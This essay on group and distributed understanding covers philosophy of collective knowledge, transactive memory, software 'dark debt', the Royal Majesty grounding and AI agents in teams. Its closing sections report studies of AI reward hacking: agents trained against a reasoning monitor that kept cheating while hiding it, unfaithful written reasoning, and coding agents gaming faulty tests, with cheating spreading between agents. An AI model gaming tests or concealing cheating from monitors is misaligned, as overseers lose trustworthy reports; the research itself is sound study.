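Good predictions are not enough to show that a group has beliefs of its own, though. A third group, the Summative Class, gives whichever answer most of its members agree on and avoids contradicting itself. Treating the class as one agent predicts its answers well, but so does asking the members what they think. "The class believes it" therefore means "most of its members believe it".

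Real groups would fall somewhere between these cases, and Delarivière thinks the difference is one of degree. If one member always answers the questions on theory and another does the exercises, it is easy to trace each answer to a person. It is also easy to explain the answers of a group that takes averages. If one member thinks that 3 + 2 is 4 and another thinks it is 6, the group answers 5, which neither believed, but the calculation is obvious. As the route from members to answers becomes more complicated, describing the group in terms of its members becomes less useful. He compares this with writing. Someone who reprints *Hamlet* is not its author, but someone who built a coherent novel out of sentences from other books would deserve most of the credit, even if a reader could trace every sentence to its source.

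Delarivière doesn't claim that any existing group meets his standard. Surprisingly, his test can count against well-run teams. At Dependable Autobody, the fixed order of work makes it easy to see which specialist contributed what, so the shop is a poor candidate for understanding as a group. A team whose answers emerge from long discussion, with individual contributions that are hard to separate, is a better candidate if its answers are as good. Boyd argues that clear roles help members rely on each other, but under Delarivière's test those roles also make it easier to explain the group's answers by what each member contributed, without attributing understanding to the group.

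Two groups with the same abilities can get different verdicts on whether the group understands. Delarivière accepts this because he thinks the difference lies in which description explains more, not in what the groups can do. That is a reasonable way to choose between explanations, but it is less helpful to a manager who wants to know what the team will be able to do next month and therefore needs to know which people its abilities depend on.

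### Understanding as loose talk

Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, deny that explaining science requires groups that understand. They defend fictionalism, on which a sentence such as "neuroscientists as a community understand how hunger affects aggression" can be useful without being literally true. They propose to treat it as loose talk for a situation in which:

- at least one member of the community understands the matter, partly because of social factors in that community
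- the understanding has reached others in the way the community's norms require, typically through publication.

For Khalifa and Goldberg, one member who understands is enough, whereas deflationists require most members to understand. Deflationists also think it is literally true that the community understands, whereas Khalifa and Goldberg treat this as a convenient approximation, like saying that a train leaves at three when it leaves at two minutes past.

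Their main evidence is a detailed look at how the community helps its members. One review article on aggression covers the effects of hunger in one paragraph, which draws on twelve papers by 67 co-authors. In one of those papers, three researchers compared three possible hormonal explanations for why hungry male zebra finches are more aggressive. They borrowed a method of sampling brain tissue from work on rats and measured hormones with commercial test kits. They also kept the males away from females, because breeding makes finches aggressive too and colleagues would have rejected a study that neglected this.

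All of that helped the three understand the finches, but the company that made the test kits did not gain that understanding, just as a thermometer's manufacturer does not know the temperature in a customer's living room. Khalifa and Goldberg argue that published results and shared standards are similarly part of an environment that makes it easier for individuals to understand things. Claiming that something beyond those individuals also understands would, they argue, explain nothing more.

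They treat automated research in the same way. Suppose a thermometer in a laboratory posts its readings on a website that nobody visits. The team could find out the temperature but does not know it. Software that discovers causes and publishes them, they say, puts scientists in a position to understand, but somebody still has to take up the results. They also argue that someone must be accountable when an instrument goes wrong, and the instrument cannot be. On this point they are much closer to Lackey than to Povich.

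Copernicus is a harder case for Khalifa and Goldberg. He published his theory that the planets orbit the Sun in 1543, when most astronomers still put the Earth at the centre. Their view implies that it is acceptable to say "the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543", which probably sounds false to most people. Khalifa and Goldberg reply that the sentence normally suggests that the understanding was available to other astronomers, and that a speaker can cancel this suggestion by adding "though few of its members could appreciate this at the time". They are also recommending how to use such sentences, not describing how people already use them.

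They claim only that fictionalism does at least as well as its rivals, and they limit their argument to whole scientific communities, such as neuroscience or medicine. They take no position on laboratories, co-authors or groups outside science. This limit matters because a profession is much more loosely organised than a garage. Someone could agree that "medicine understands" is not literally true and still think that a surgical team understands an operation together.

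### One team, three verdicts

Suppose the online shop has moved to a bank that ignores request numbers, and the double refunds have returned. The full explanation combines three facts: the program's thirty-second wait, the new bank's longer delay and the ignored numbers. The three accounts differ on whether the team understands the problem, depending on how the engineers hold these facts. Extending fictionalism to a team of six goes beyond Khalifa and Goldberg's argument.

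| How the engineers hold the explanation | Boyd | Delarivière | Khalifa and Goldberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer worked it out alone and wrote it up for colleagues who contributed nothing | No, because the reliance runs one way | "The team" is shorthand for that engineer | Yes, as loose talk, if working in the team helped the engineer |
| Three engineers hold one fact each and are relying on one another to explain the fault, but nobody has connected the facts yet | Yes | Mostly shorthand, because it is easy to trace each fact to a person | No |
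| Three engineers hold one fact each and do not talk | No | No, because the team gives only fragments of an answer | No |
| The team explains fault after fault through discussions too tangled to trace to individuals | Yes, if the members recognise that they need each other | The nearest to a clear yes | Only for faults that some engineer ends up understanding |

Boyd's verdict on the three engineers who have not yet connected their facts is the most doubtful of these. His two conditions seem to hold, since the team has all the facts and its members are relying on each other to explain the fault. But if a customer rang at that moment to ask why the refund had come twice, nobody could say. The team has a good chance of understanding the fault soon, but does not understand it yet. It would be better to require that the group can give the explanation, as Boyd says Dependable Autobody can.

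With that change, Boyd and fictionalists would seldom disagree about the refunds, because at least one of the three engineers will probably grasp the explanation as soon as they produce it in a meeting. The two sides would still disagree about the single engineer who worked everything out alone. That case matters in practice because the shop would lose the explanation's only defender if that engineer resigned.

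Boyd and a fictionalist would disagree for much longer about the ninety-nine physicists. The few who drafted the paper understood the most about the data, so a fictionalist can say that the team understood the experiment to the degree that those few did. But no meeting could have given any one of the physicists mastery of the beam, the cameras, the five analyses and the theory. Boyd can still say that the physicists together understood the whole experiment, while a fictionalist has to say that nobody did.

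## When every part is understood and the whole is not

Boyd and the fictionalists disagree about who understood the physicists' experiment, but on both views something is missing when a team's members understand every part of a system and nobody, alone or with colleagues, can explain how the parts interact. The gap is at the interfaces, where two parts affect each other, and most systems can have far more interfaces than parts.

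Suppose the online shop's system has six subsystems: checkout, stock, payments, refunds, customer emails and accounts. Each can affect the other five, so counting each pair once gives (6 × 5)/2 = 15 interfaces. In general, n subsystems have n(n − 1)/2 interfaces.

Now suppose each of the six engineers understands one subsystem and its interface with the next one on the list. The list wraps around, so the accounts engineer understands the interface with the checkout. Between them, the engineers understand every subsystem and six of the interfaces, but none of them understands the other nine interfaces.

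One of the nine is the interface between stock and refunds. The refunds program counts an item as returned as soon as the customer gets the money back. The stock program puts every returned item on sale again. Both rules are sensible, and each engineer can explain one of them. But when the shop refunds a customer for a broken kettle and lets them keep it, the stock program puts that kettle back on sale, and the shop will sell a kettle it doesn't have.

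The gap widens as the system grows, even if the shop hires one engineer for every new subsystem:

| Subsystems and engineers | Interfaces | Understood round the ring | Understood by nobody | Average per engineer needed to cover them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 | 54 | 5.5 |
| 24 | 276 | 24 | 252 | 11.5 |

If each engineer also learns the interface with the previous subsystem on the list, two people will understand each of the six interfaces, but nobody will understand any of the other nine. Overlapping knowledge like that of the *Palau*'s sailors helps a team catch mistakes, but it closes this gap only if it includes pairs of subsystems that nobody has studied.

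The count can exaggerate the problem, because good designers try to ensure that most pairs of subsystems hardly affect each other. It can also understate the problem, because some faults occur only when three subsystems interact, and six subsystems can form 20 groups of three. The shop's double refunds came from a combination of three facts, so a team with an expert on each pair of them might still have missed the fault.

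### Knowing whom to ask

Teams cope with divided knowledge partly through transactive memory, a shared record of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea and was especially interested in couples. One partner may remember relatives' birthdays while the other remembers when the car needs a service, and each knows when to ask the other.

A team's record of who knows what can form by accident. An engineer happens to take the first call from the bank, so colleagues send the next question about the bank to the same person, who learns more each time. After a year the team has a bank expert whom nobody appointed. Members can also tell one another what they are good at, or a manager can assign the roles.

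Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three. Those who had trained in a group stayed together, while the rest joined new groups. Each group recalled the procedure and then built a radio. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

The researchers also checked videotapes for signs of transactive memory, such as members specialising in different steps, coordinating smoothly and trusting one another's knowledge. These signs accounted for most of the benefit of training together.

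Knowing who is good at what seems to matter more to a group's performance than friendship or practice at working in a group. In later experiments by Moreland, Argote and their colleagues, some people trained in one group and then had to build the radio in another, and they lost the advantage of having trained together. In a further experiment, people who had trained alone received written information about one another's skills, and their groups did about as well as those that had trained together.

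In a review of later research, Lewis and Herndon (2011) found that laboratory and field studies consistently linked transactive memory with better group performance. A 2010 meta-analysis by Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition more broadly, including how far members share an understanding of the task. They found a strong link with performance, which remained after they accounted for members' motivation and teamwork. Correlations cannot establish the direction of cause, since members of a team that works well may also learn more about one another, but the radio experiments show that at least part of the link comes from transactive memory improving performance.

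Everyone in those experiments had learned the whole procedure, so the group only had to remember it. If nobody understands how refunds affect stock, a record of who knows what cannot lead anyone to a person who does. The record may even hide the gap, because the stock engineer can assume that the refunds engineer has thought about it, and vice versa.

### Facts that only one member holds

Even if somebody has the missing fact, the rest of the group may never hear it. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom clearly had more good points than the others. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. For other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each student saw only a few of that candidate's good points.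 The four students still had all the facts between them, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know has a 24% chance of going unmentioned (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it comes up 76% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour.

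In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups that had to pool their facts to find the best answer were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had full information.

Transactive memory can help here. Stasser and colleagues had groups of three discuss a murder mystery and gave each member extra clues about one suspect. The groups brought up more of these clues when everybody knew from the start who had extra information about whom.

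All these groups knew what they had to decide and only had to pool their facts. Until a fault appears in the payment system, the shop's engineers are worse off, because the one who knows the bank's sixty-second limit has no reason to mention it and the others have no reason to ask.

### Feeling that one understands

People would search harder for gaps in their understanding if they noticed them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overrate their grasp of how ordinary things work, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

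1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
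5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may confuse being able to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. An engineer who uses a colleague's subsystem every day could similarly mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works.

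According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the illusion may also contribute to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which most non-experts overestimate their abilities at many kinds of task. Part of that effect is statistical, because people who score badly on a test are often unlucky as well as unskilled, so their self-ratings look too high. Researchers still debate how large that part is.

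It is also unclear what people learn from a failed explanation. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. People who struggle to explain a zip may therefore become more modest in general without finding out which step they were missing. This modesty may not change their opinions either. An earlier study suggested that explaining how a policy would work makes people's political views more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three attempts to replicate this, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, in which none of the key effects was statistically significant.

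#### Borrowing the feeling from others

People can also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. In four online experiments with nearly 700 people, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not. All then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

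In the first experiment reported in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at an average of 2.42 when scientists understood it and 1.79 when they did not. The second experiment added a case in which scientists understood it but the government kept the explanation secret. The average ratings were 1.93 when scientists could share their explanation, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when they did not understand the phenomenon. Sloman and Rabb conclude in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* that the effect occurs only when people seem to have access to the explanation.

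Two further experiments tested other explanations for the result. People might have been rating how easy the phenomenon was to understand, or might have been embarrassed to admit ignorance about something simple. But the effect was the same whether the researchers called the phenomenon easy or hard. It also persisted when they reminded people that a description is not an explanation, though the difference was then only 0.2 points. *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, found the effect in China as well.

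The differences are small, and people still rated their understanding of glowing rocks near the bottom of the scale. The effect could matter more in a team whose members already know a good deal. Each of the shop's engineers might feel a little surer of the whole system because the other five seem to understand it. If all six feel this way, their added confidence has no basis, because each is relying on the confidence of the others.

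Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists who trust AI tools as colleagues are vulnerable to the same illusion. The result about secret knowledge makes this more plausible, since an AI model will answer questions at almost any hour. But Messeri and Crockett did not test their claim with an experiment. A direct test would be to tell people that an AI model, instead of scientists, understood the glowing rock.

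A 2015 study of web searches offers indirect support. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain unrelated things than people who had not searched. An engineer who has just gotten good answers from an agent might likewise feel better able to explain a part of the system that neither has examined.

### Engineers with partial and outdated models

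Engineers who run large websites often discover that they have misunderstood their own systems. In March 2017 about twenty people met in New York to compare failures at three companies: the online marketplace Etsy, the computer company IBM and the stock exchange IEX. Researchers from Ohio State University led the discussion. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, is named after a snowstorm that kept many of the participants there an extra night.

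The report's main diagram has a line across the middle, with people above it and running software below. Nobody can see or touch anything below the line. Engineers type commands, read what appears on their screens and infer the rest from a mental model, their picture of what the system contains and how it behaves. Each engineer's model is different, incomplete and partly wrong, and it goes out of date as colleagues change the system. To work together, engineers also need some idea of what their colleagues' models contain.

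One of the three failures began when engineers wanted to set up a single test server. The company's stored version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages, did not work with one of the new applications, so somebody changed the set-up instructions to fetch the newest version instead. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes then began installing the new version on several hundred other servers, where it failed to start. Some of the monitoring tools also depended on Apache, so the engineers lost those too. The site survived because the updating process was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

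In another case, a program that processed logs slowed down and held up the main server. This would normally have done little harm, but the company had also installed a program that recorded every command the operators typed. Each command now hung until the attempt to record it timed out, which slowed the engineers' search for the fault.

In both cases, the people involved knew the individual programs well but were surprised by how the programs affected each other. The participants called this kind of weakness "dark debt". It lies mainly in the interactions between parts, so engineers cannot find it by examining the parts separately, and it stays invisible until something fails. SNAFUcatchers doubt that better design and testing would prevent it, because companies had already used such methods on the systems that failed. Those failures show that the methods miss some weaknesses, but better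 tests might still help.

David Woods, who supervised the report, makes the more general claim that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. The report calls this Woods's theorem. Woods (2019) adds that people keep their old models long after those models stop applying.

Despite its name, the claim is a generalisation from experience, not a mathematical result. The interface count gives it some support. An engineer who understands one subsystem and one interface has covered 2 of the 21 subsystems and interfaces in a six-part system, or about 10%. In a twelve-part system the same knowledge covers 2 of 78, or less than 3%. But these percentages measure how much a model includes, not how accurate it is, and a rough model can be accurate enough if it leaves out only what doesn't matter.

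All three teams contained the problem before it became a complete outage, which shows that engineers can repair a system that none of them fully understands. They guessed at causes, tested the guesses and corrected their models as they went. One participant thought the group's skill lay in updating its model efficiently rather than in having a good one to begin with. The companies chose the three cases themselves, so the cases cannot show how often such failures happen.

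### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. About 34 hours later, with 1,509 people on board, it ran aground on a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost business cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

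A GPS receiver made by Raytheon calculated the ship's position from satellite signals and sent it to an autopilot made by another company, STN Atlas. The autopilot used these positions to keep the ship on a planned track, correcting for wind and current. If the receiver lost the satellite signals, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. Dead reckoning does not allow for sideways drift.

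Within about an hour of departure, the receiver's antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. Nobody noticed. The receiver had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. From then on, wind and sea pushed the ship west at an average of about half a knot, while the map on the main display showed it on course.

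#### Two makers and one mark

The autopilot could not detect the change because the two makers had different ideas about how a receiver should report it. The industry's data standard had no code for this kind of receiver to indicate that it was using dead reckoning. Raytheon's designers therefore labelled all positions as GPS positions, but added an "invalid" mark to those from dead reckoning. STN Atlas's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop sending new positions, so they did not program the autopilot to check for the mark.

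| Who | What they understood | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Raytheon's designers | When the receiver switches to dead reckoning, and how it marks the data | The autopilot does not check the mark |
| STN Atlas's designers | What the autopilot checks before using a position | A GPS receiver may send positions from dead reckoning |
| The ship's officers | What "SOL" and "DR" mean, and that an alarm sounds when positions jump | The alarm cannot detect a switch to dead reckoning |

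The officers relied on an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position was more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot continuously worked out by dead reckoning. In normal operation the receiver's position is close to the true one, so a large distance between the two calculated positions means that something is wrong. After the receiver switched to dead reckoning, both positions were calculated using the same compass and speed instrument, so they stayed close together however far both were from the true position.

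Hutchins, in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, explains that people can detect an error only by comparing two or more representations of the same thing. He describes an airline procedure in which one pilot sets a new altitude, announces it and points at the display until the other reads it aloud. By his count, this gives the crew eight opportunities to catch an error instead of four. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* also made many comparisons. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart agreed with the map. Comparing the two could not reveal an error in the receiver, just as two pilots who copy speeds from the same wrong card cannot find the mistake by comparing their speeds.

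The ship also had Loran-C, a separate system that found its position from radio stations on land. Loran-C gave the correct position where the ship grounded. The navigator and the chief officer said they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately to verify the position. The autopilot could use only one system at a time and could not compare them.

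#### Warnings from outside the system

On the last evening, the officers also had evidence independent of the receiver. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a target on the radar roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lane. The glare of the setting sun prevented him from confirming it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles further west.

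The second officer, who took over at 20:00, did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and the ship was "on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that should not have been visible from the shipping lane, and finally blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3.

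The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their lack of training, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* objects that this analysis concentrates on automation and almost ignores basic seamanship. This objection is partly unfair, because the NTSB also said that the officers could have avoided the grounding by following long-established practice near land. An officer could have seen that the lights were wrong without understanding the autopilot. But his mistake would not have endangered the ship if somebody had noticed the mismatch between the receiver and the autopilot.

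### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Knowledge of MCAS was split among several groups. Boeing's engineers first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, and that version could move the horizontal tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. They later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and a single sensor could trigger it. Some officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, knew only the earlier version. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned of it only after the first crash.

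Boeing's safety analysts assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the tail. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The people who knew the software, MCAS, misjudged what pilots would do, and the pilots did not know about MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that year that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

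This was a case of deception as well as of people failing to put their knowledge together. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Better records of who knew what would have helped the officials find the right person to ask, but could not have ensured an honest answer.

### What hindsight can distort

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had supposedly ended, then asked how likely each possible outcome had been, given the events described. People rated the outcome they had been told as more likely, even when it was false.

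SNAFUcatchers make the same point about software. Once a failure has revealed how two parts affect each other, the connection looks obvious, and engineers may conclude that somebody should have seen it. Similarly, a reader of the accident report learns of the buoy, the lights and the discoloured water one after another, already knowing what they mean, whereas the officers encountered them over several hours, on a ship whose navigation system had been reliable for three and a half years.

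One way to limit this bias is to judge people by what they already had reason to do. The crew's own practice was to set the depth alarm to 3 metres at sea, and the captain's standing orders required the second officer to report that he had not seen a buoy. We can call departing from either a failure without relying on hindsight. It is much harder to say that an officer should have wondered whether the autopilot checked a mark in the receiver's data.

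Hindsight also affects which cases people study. Investigators report on interfaces that failed, but hardly anyone writes about those that nobody understood and never caused trouble. The shop's engineers can therefore learn from accident reports how an unexamined interface does harm, but not how many of their nine interfaces are dangerous.

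## What changes when AI agents replace instruments and colleagues

The shop's engineers could ask an AI agent to examine the nine interfaces that none of them understands. In distributed cognition terms, the agent is one more medium that information passes through. Elmqvist and colleagues treat a glance at a colleague, a note on paper and a gauge reading as the same kind of event. This makes it easier to follow a number from place to place, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when one part of the system takes over another's job.

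An AI agent can replace an instrument and a colleague at the same time. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes a chatbot as both a cognitive artefact, like a notebook, and a "quasi-Other", which people talk to as if it were a person and which seems to confirm what they think. Its main example is a man who told a chatbot that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A notebook could only have recorded the plan, but the chatbot assured him that the plan could work.

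Charts, colleagues and agents differ on five counts:

| | Paper chart | Human colleague | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Everything it holds is on the page | Others see and hear what the person does and says | Others can read its commands, files and written reasoning, but hardly the process behind them |
| Trust | Its makers answer for it | Answers for their own work | Cannot answer for its work |
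| Independence | Every copy has the same misprints | Shares some errors with people of similar training | Shares many errors with other agents, even those that run on different models |
| Learning | Stays as printed | Starts in a junior post and takes the knowledge along | May fill the junior posts in which people used to learn |
| Division of labour | Holds some of the information | Does some of the work | May do all of it |

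### Inspection

Hutchins could study a cockpit because many of its representations are visible, though he could only infer what the pilots remembered.

People can read much of what an agent does, because its operators can keep every command it runs, every file it changes and every message it sends to other agents. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, although some companies show customers only a summary. Engineers can also restart an agent from the same point, change one line of what it reads and see whether it acts differently, which they can't do with a colleague. The calculation that produces each word is much harder to read, because it uses billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and researchers can interpret only some of it.

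The written reasoning can leave out factors that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of that calculation. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so these figures are a reason for caution about current agents but don't measure how they behave.

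Attempts to improve an agent's reasoning can make it less informative. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, recounts a 2025 experiment in which a monitor could detect when coding agents cheated by reading their reasoning. Researchers then used the monitor's verdicts to train the agents. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

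For this reason, Vaid's own experiments on cheating that spreads from agent to agent do not depend on what agents write. Agents that copied a cheat often wrote that they did so because the system had accepted it. To test this explanation, Vaid showed other agents the same cheat with a different label and counted how many copied it. Engineers who doubt an agent's account of its own work can use the same method.

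### Trust

Hardwig's physicists could not check most of one another's work. Many philosophers conclude that such teams need trust, in a stronger sense than reliance. If a climber's rope breaks, it has disappointed the climber but not betrayed anyone, whereas a colleague who invents data has betrayed the team. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI does not fit this picture:

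1. Scientists depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. Such dependence is acceptable only if someone who understands the work can answer for it, and if the community keeps watch through training, records and peer review.
3. For an ordinary instrument, the people who designed and built it can answer for it.
4. Nobody, including the developers, can follow all the steps by which some AI systems reach their results.
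5. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for those results, and scientists who use them rely on them blindly.

The fourth step uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to people who cannot follow its steps. Often they could learn to, as a navigator could learn why a nomogram works. Humphreys calls the opacity essential when human limits make such learning impossible.

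Koskinen's example is a small printed patch of swirling colours. When researchers put it in a scene, image-recognition programs labelled the photograph a toaster, whatever else was there. Scientists would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but they might miss a subtler mistake of the same kind.

One response is that scientists can test an opaque system thoroughly and rely on it if it keeps getting things right. Koskinen agrees that scientists do this, but replies that a good record only gives them grounds for reliance, not a person to trust. Another response is to count the scientist and the system as one extended agent, for which the scientist is responsible. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the human can notice when something goes wrong, which users of an opaque system often can't. In a 2015 article, Clark dropped that condition because people don't monitor their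 own memories either. But Otto accepted his notebook's entries automatically, and Koskinen points out that scientists don't treat the output of opaque systems that way.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. Parents are usually liable for damage done by a three-year-old, even though they can't follow the child's brain processes step by step. Researchers don't fully know how they reach their own conclusions, so by Koskinen's standard they could not be responsible even for those. Peters thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Science already deals with opaque human minds through methods training, replication and reporting rules, and developers and independent auditors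 could set up equivalents for AI. Peters also worries that companies could use Koskinen's argument as an excuse, claiming that nobody is able to take responsibility for their products.

Peters is right that responsibility cannot require complete knowledge of the inner process. The child is a weaker example, because a parent who pays for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen's reply about researchers is that colleagues can demand a public justification for a scientist's claim and check it without knowing how the scientist arrived at it, while with a program that labels photographs, they may have only the label to check. Peters answers that software can now construct explanations for such results after the fact, much as people do for their own.

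Both were writing mainly about systems that classify and predict. An agent that repairs a payment program gives engineers more to check, because they can read and test the new code wherever it came from. Koskinen's objection applies less to the code than to the agent's reports, such as a claim that it has read all fifteen interfaces and found nothing wrong.

Peters's standard is also harder to meet for a company that rents a model than for a laboratory that builds one. The engineers know about the shop's bank and can limit what the agent may do, but only the model's developer, which doesn't know about the bank, can change how the model is trained. Together they may be able to do everything Peters asks, in which case responsibility depends on what each knows about the other's part, as it did with the two makers of the *Royal Majesty*'s equipment.

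### Independence

A second checker is useful only for the faults that the first one misses:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose 1,000 proposed changes to the payment program each contain a fault, and two agents check them all, each missing 10%. The first agent lets 100 faults through. If the second agent's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10% of those 100, and 10 faults remain. If the two agents have similar weaknesses, the second might miss half of the 100, and 50 remain. The second agent misses 100 of the 1,000 overall in both cases, so testing each agent separately would not reveal that the similar pair lets through five times as many faults.

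Language models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The questions may explain part of this, since a tempting wrong answer could mislead any good model, and a mistake in the answer key would cause any good model to be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrated weaker models, because it accepted errors it would have made itself.

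Taking a majority vote among AI models does not necessarily give better answers than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer. Models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, according to other research.

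Using a different model as the second checker seems to help somewhat, if the two models really are different. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured difference by compressing answers from 38 models, two at a time, with file-compression software. If two models build text from similar patterns, the second answer takes up little extra space. On other questions, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared errors and the most different pairs scored 0.086, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference to this score.

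A direct test of reviewing supports the same conclusion, but less conclusively. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in programs and documents written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 43% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

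Human checkers are not independent either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

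The programs were still better in combination. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that voted averaged 131 failures. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group would have been below one. Agreement among three agents is therefore better evidence than one agent's answer, but much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

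#### Cheating that spreads

Agents that see one another's work can also pick up errors they would not have made alone. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made its program produce the required wrong answer.

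When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs. An automatic check marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The cheating rate was 4% among agents that saw only honest work in the record and 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat.

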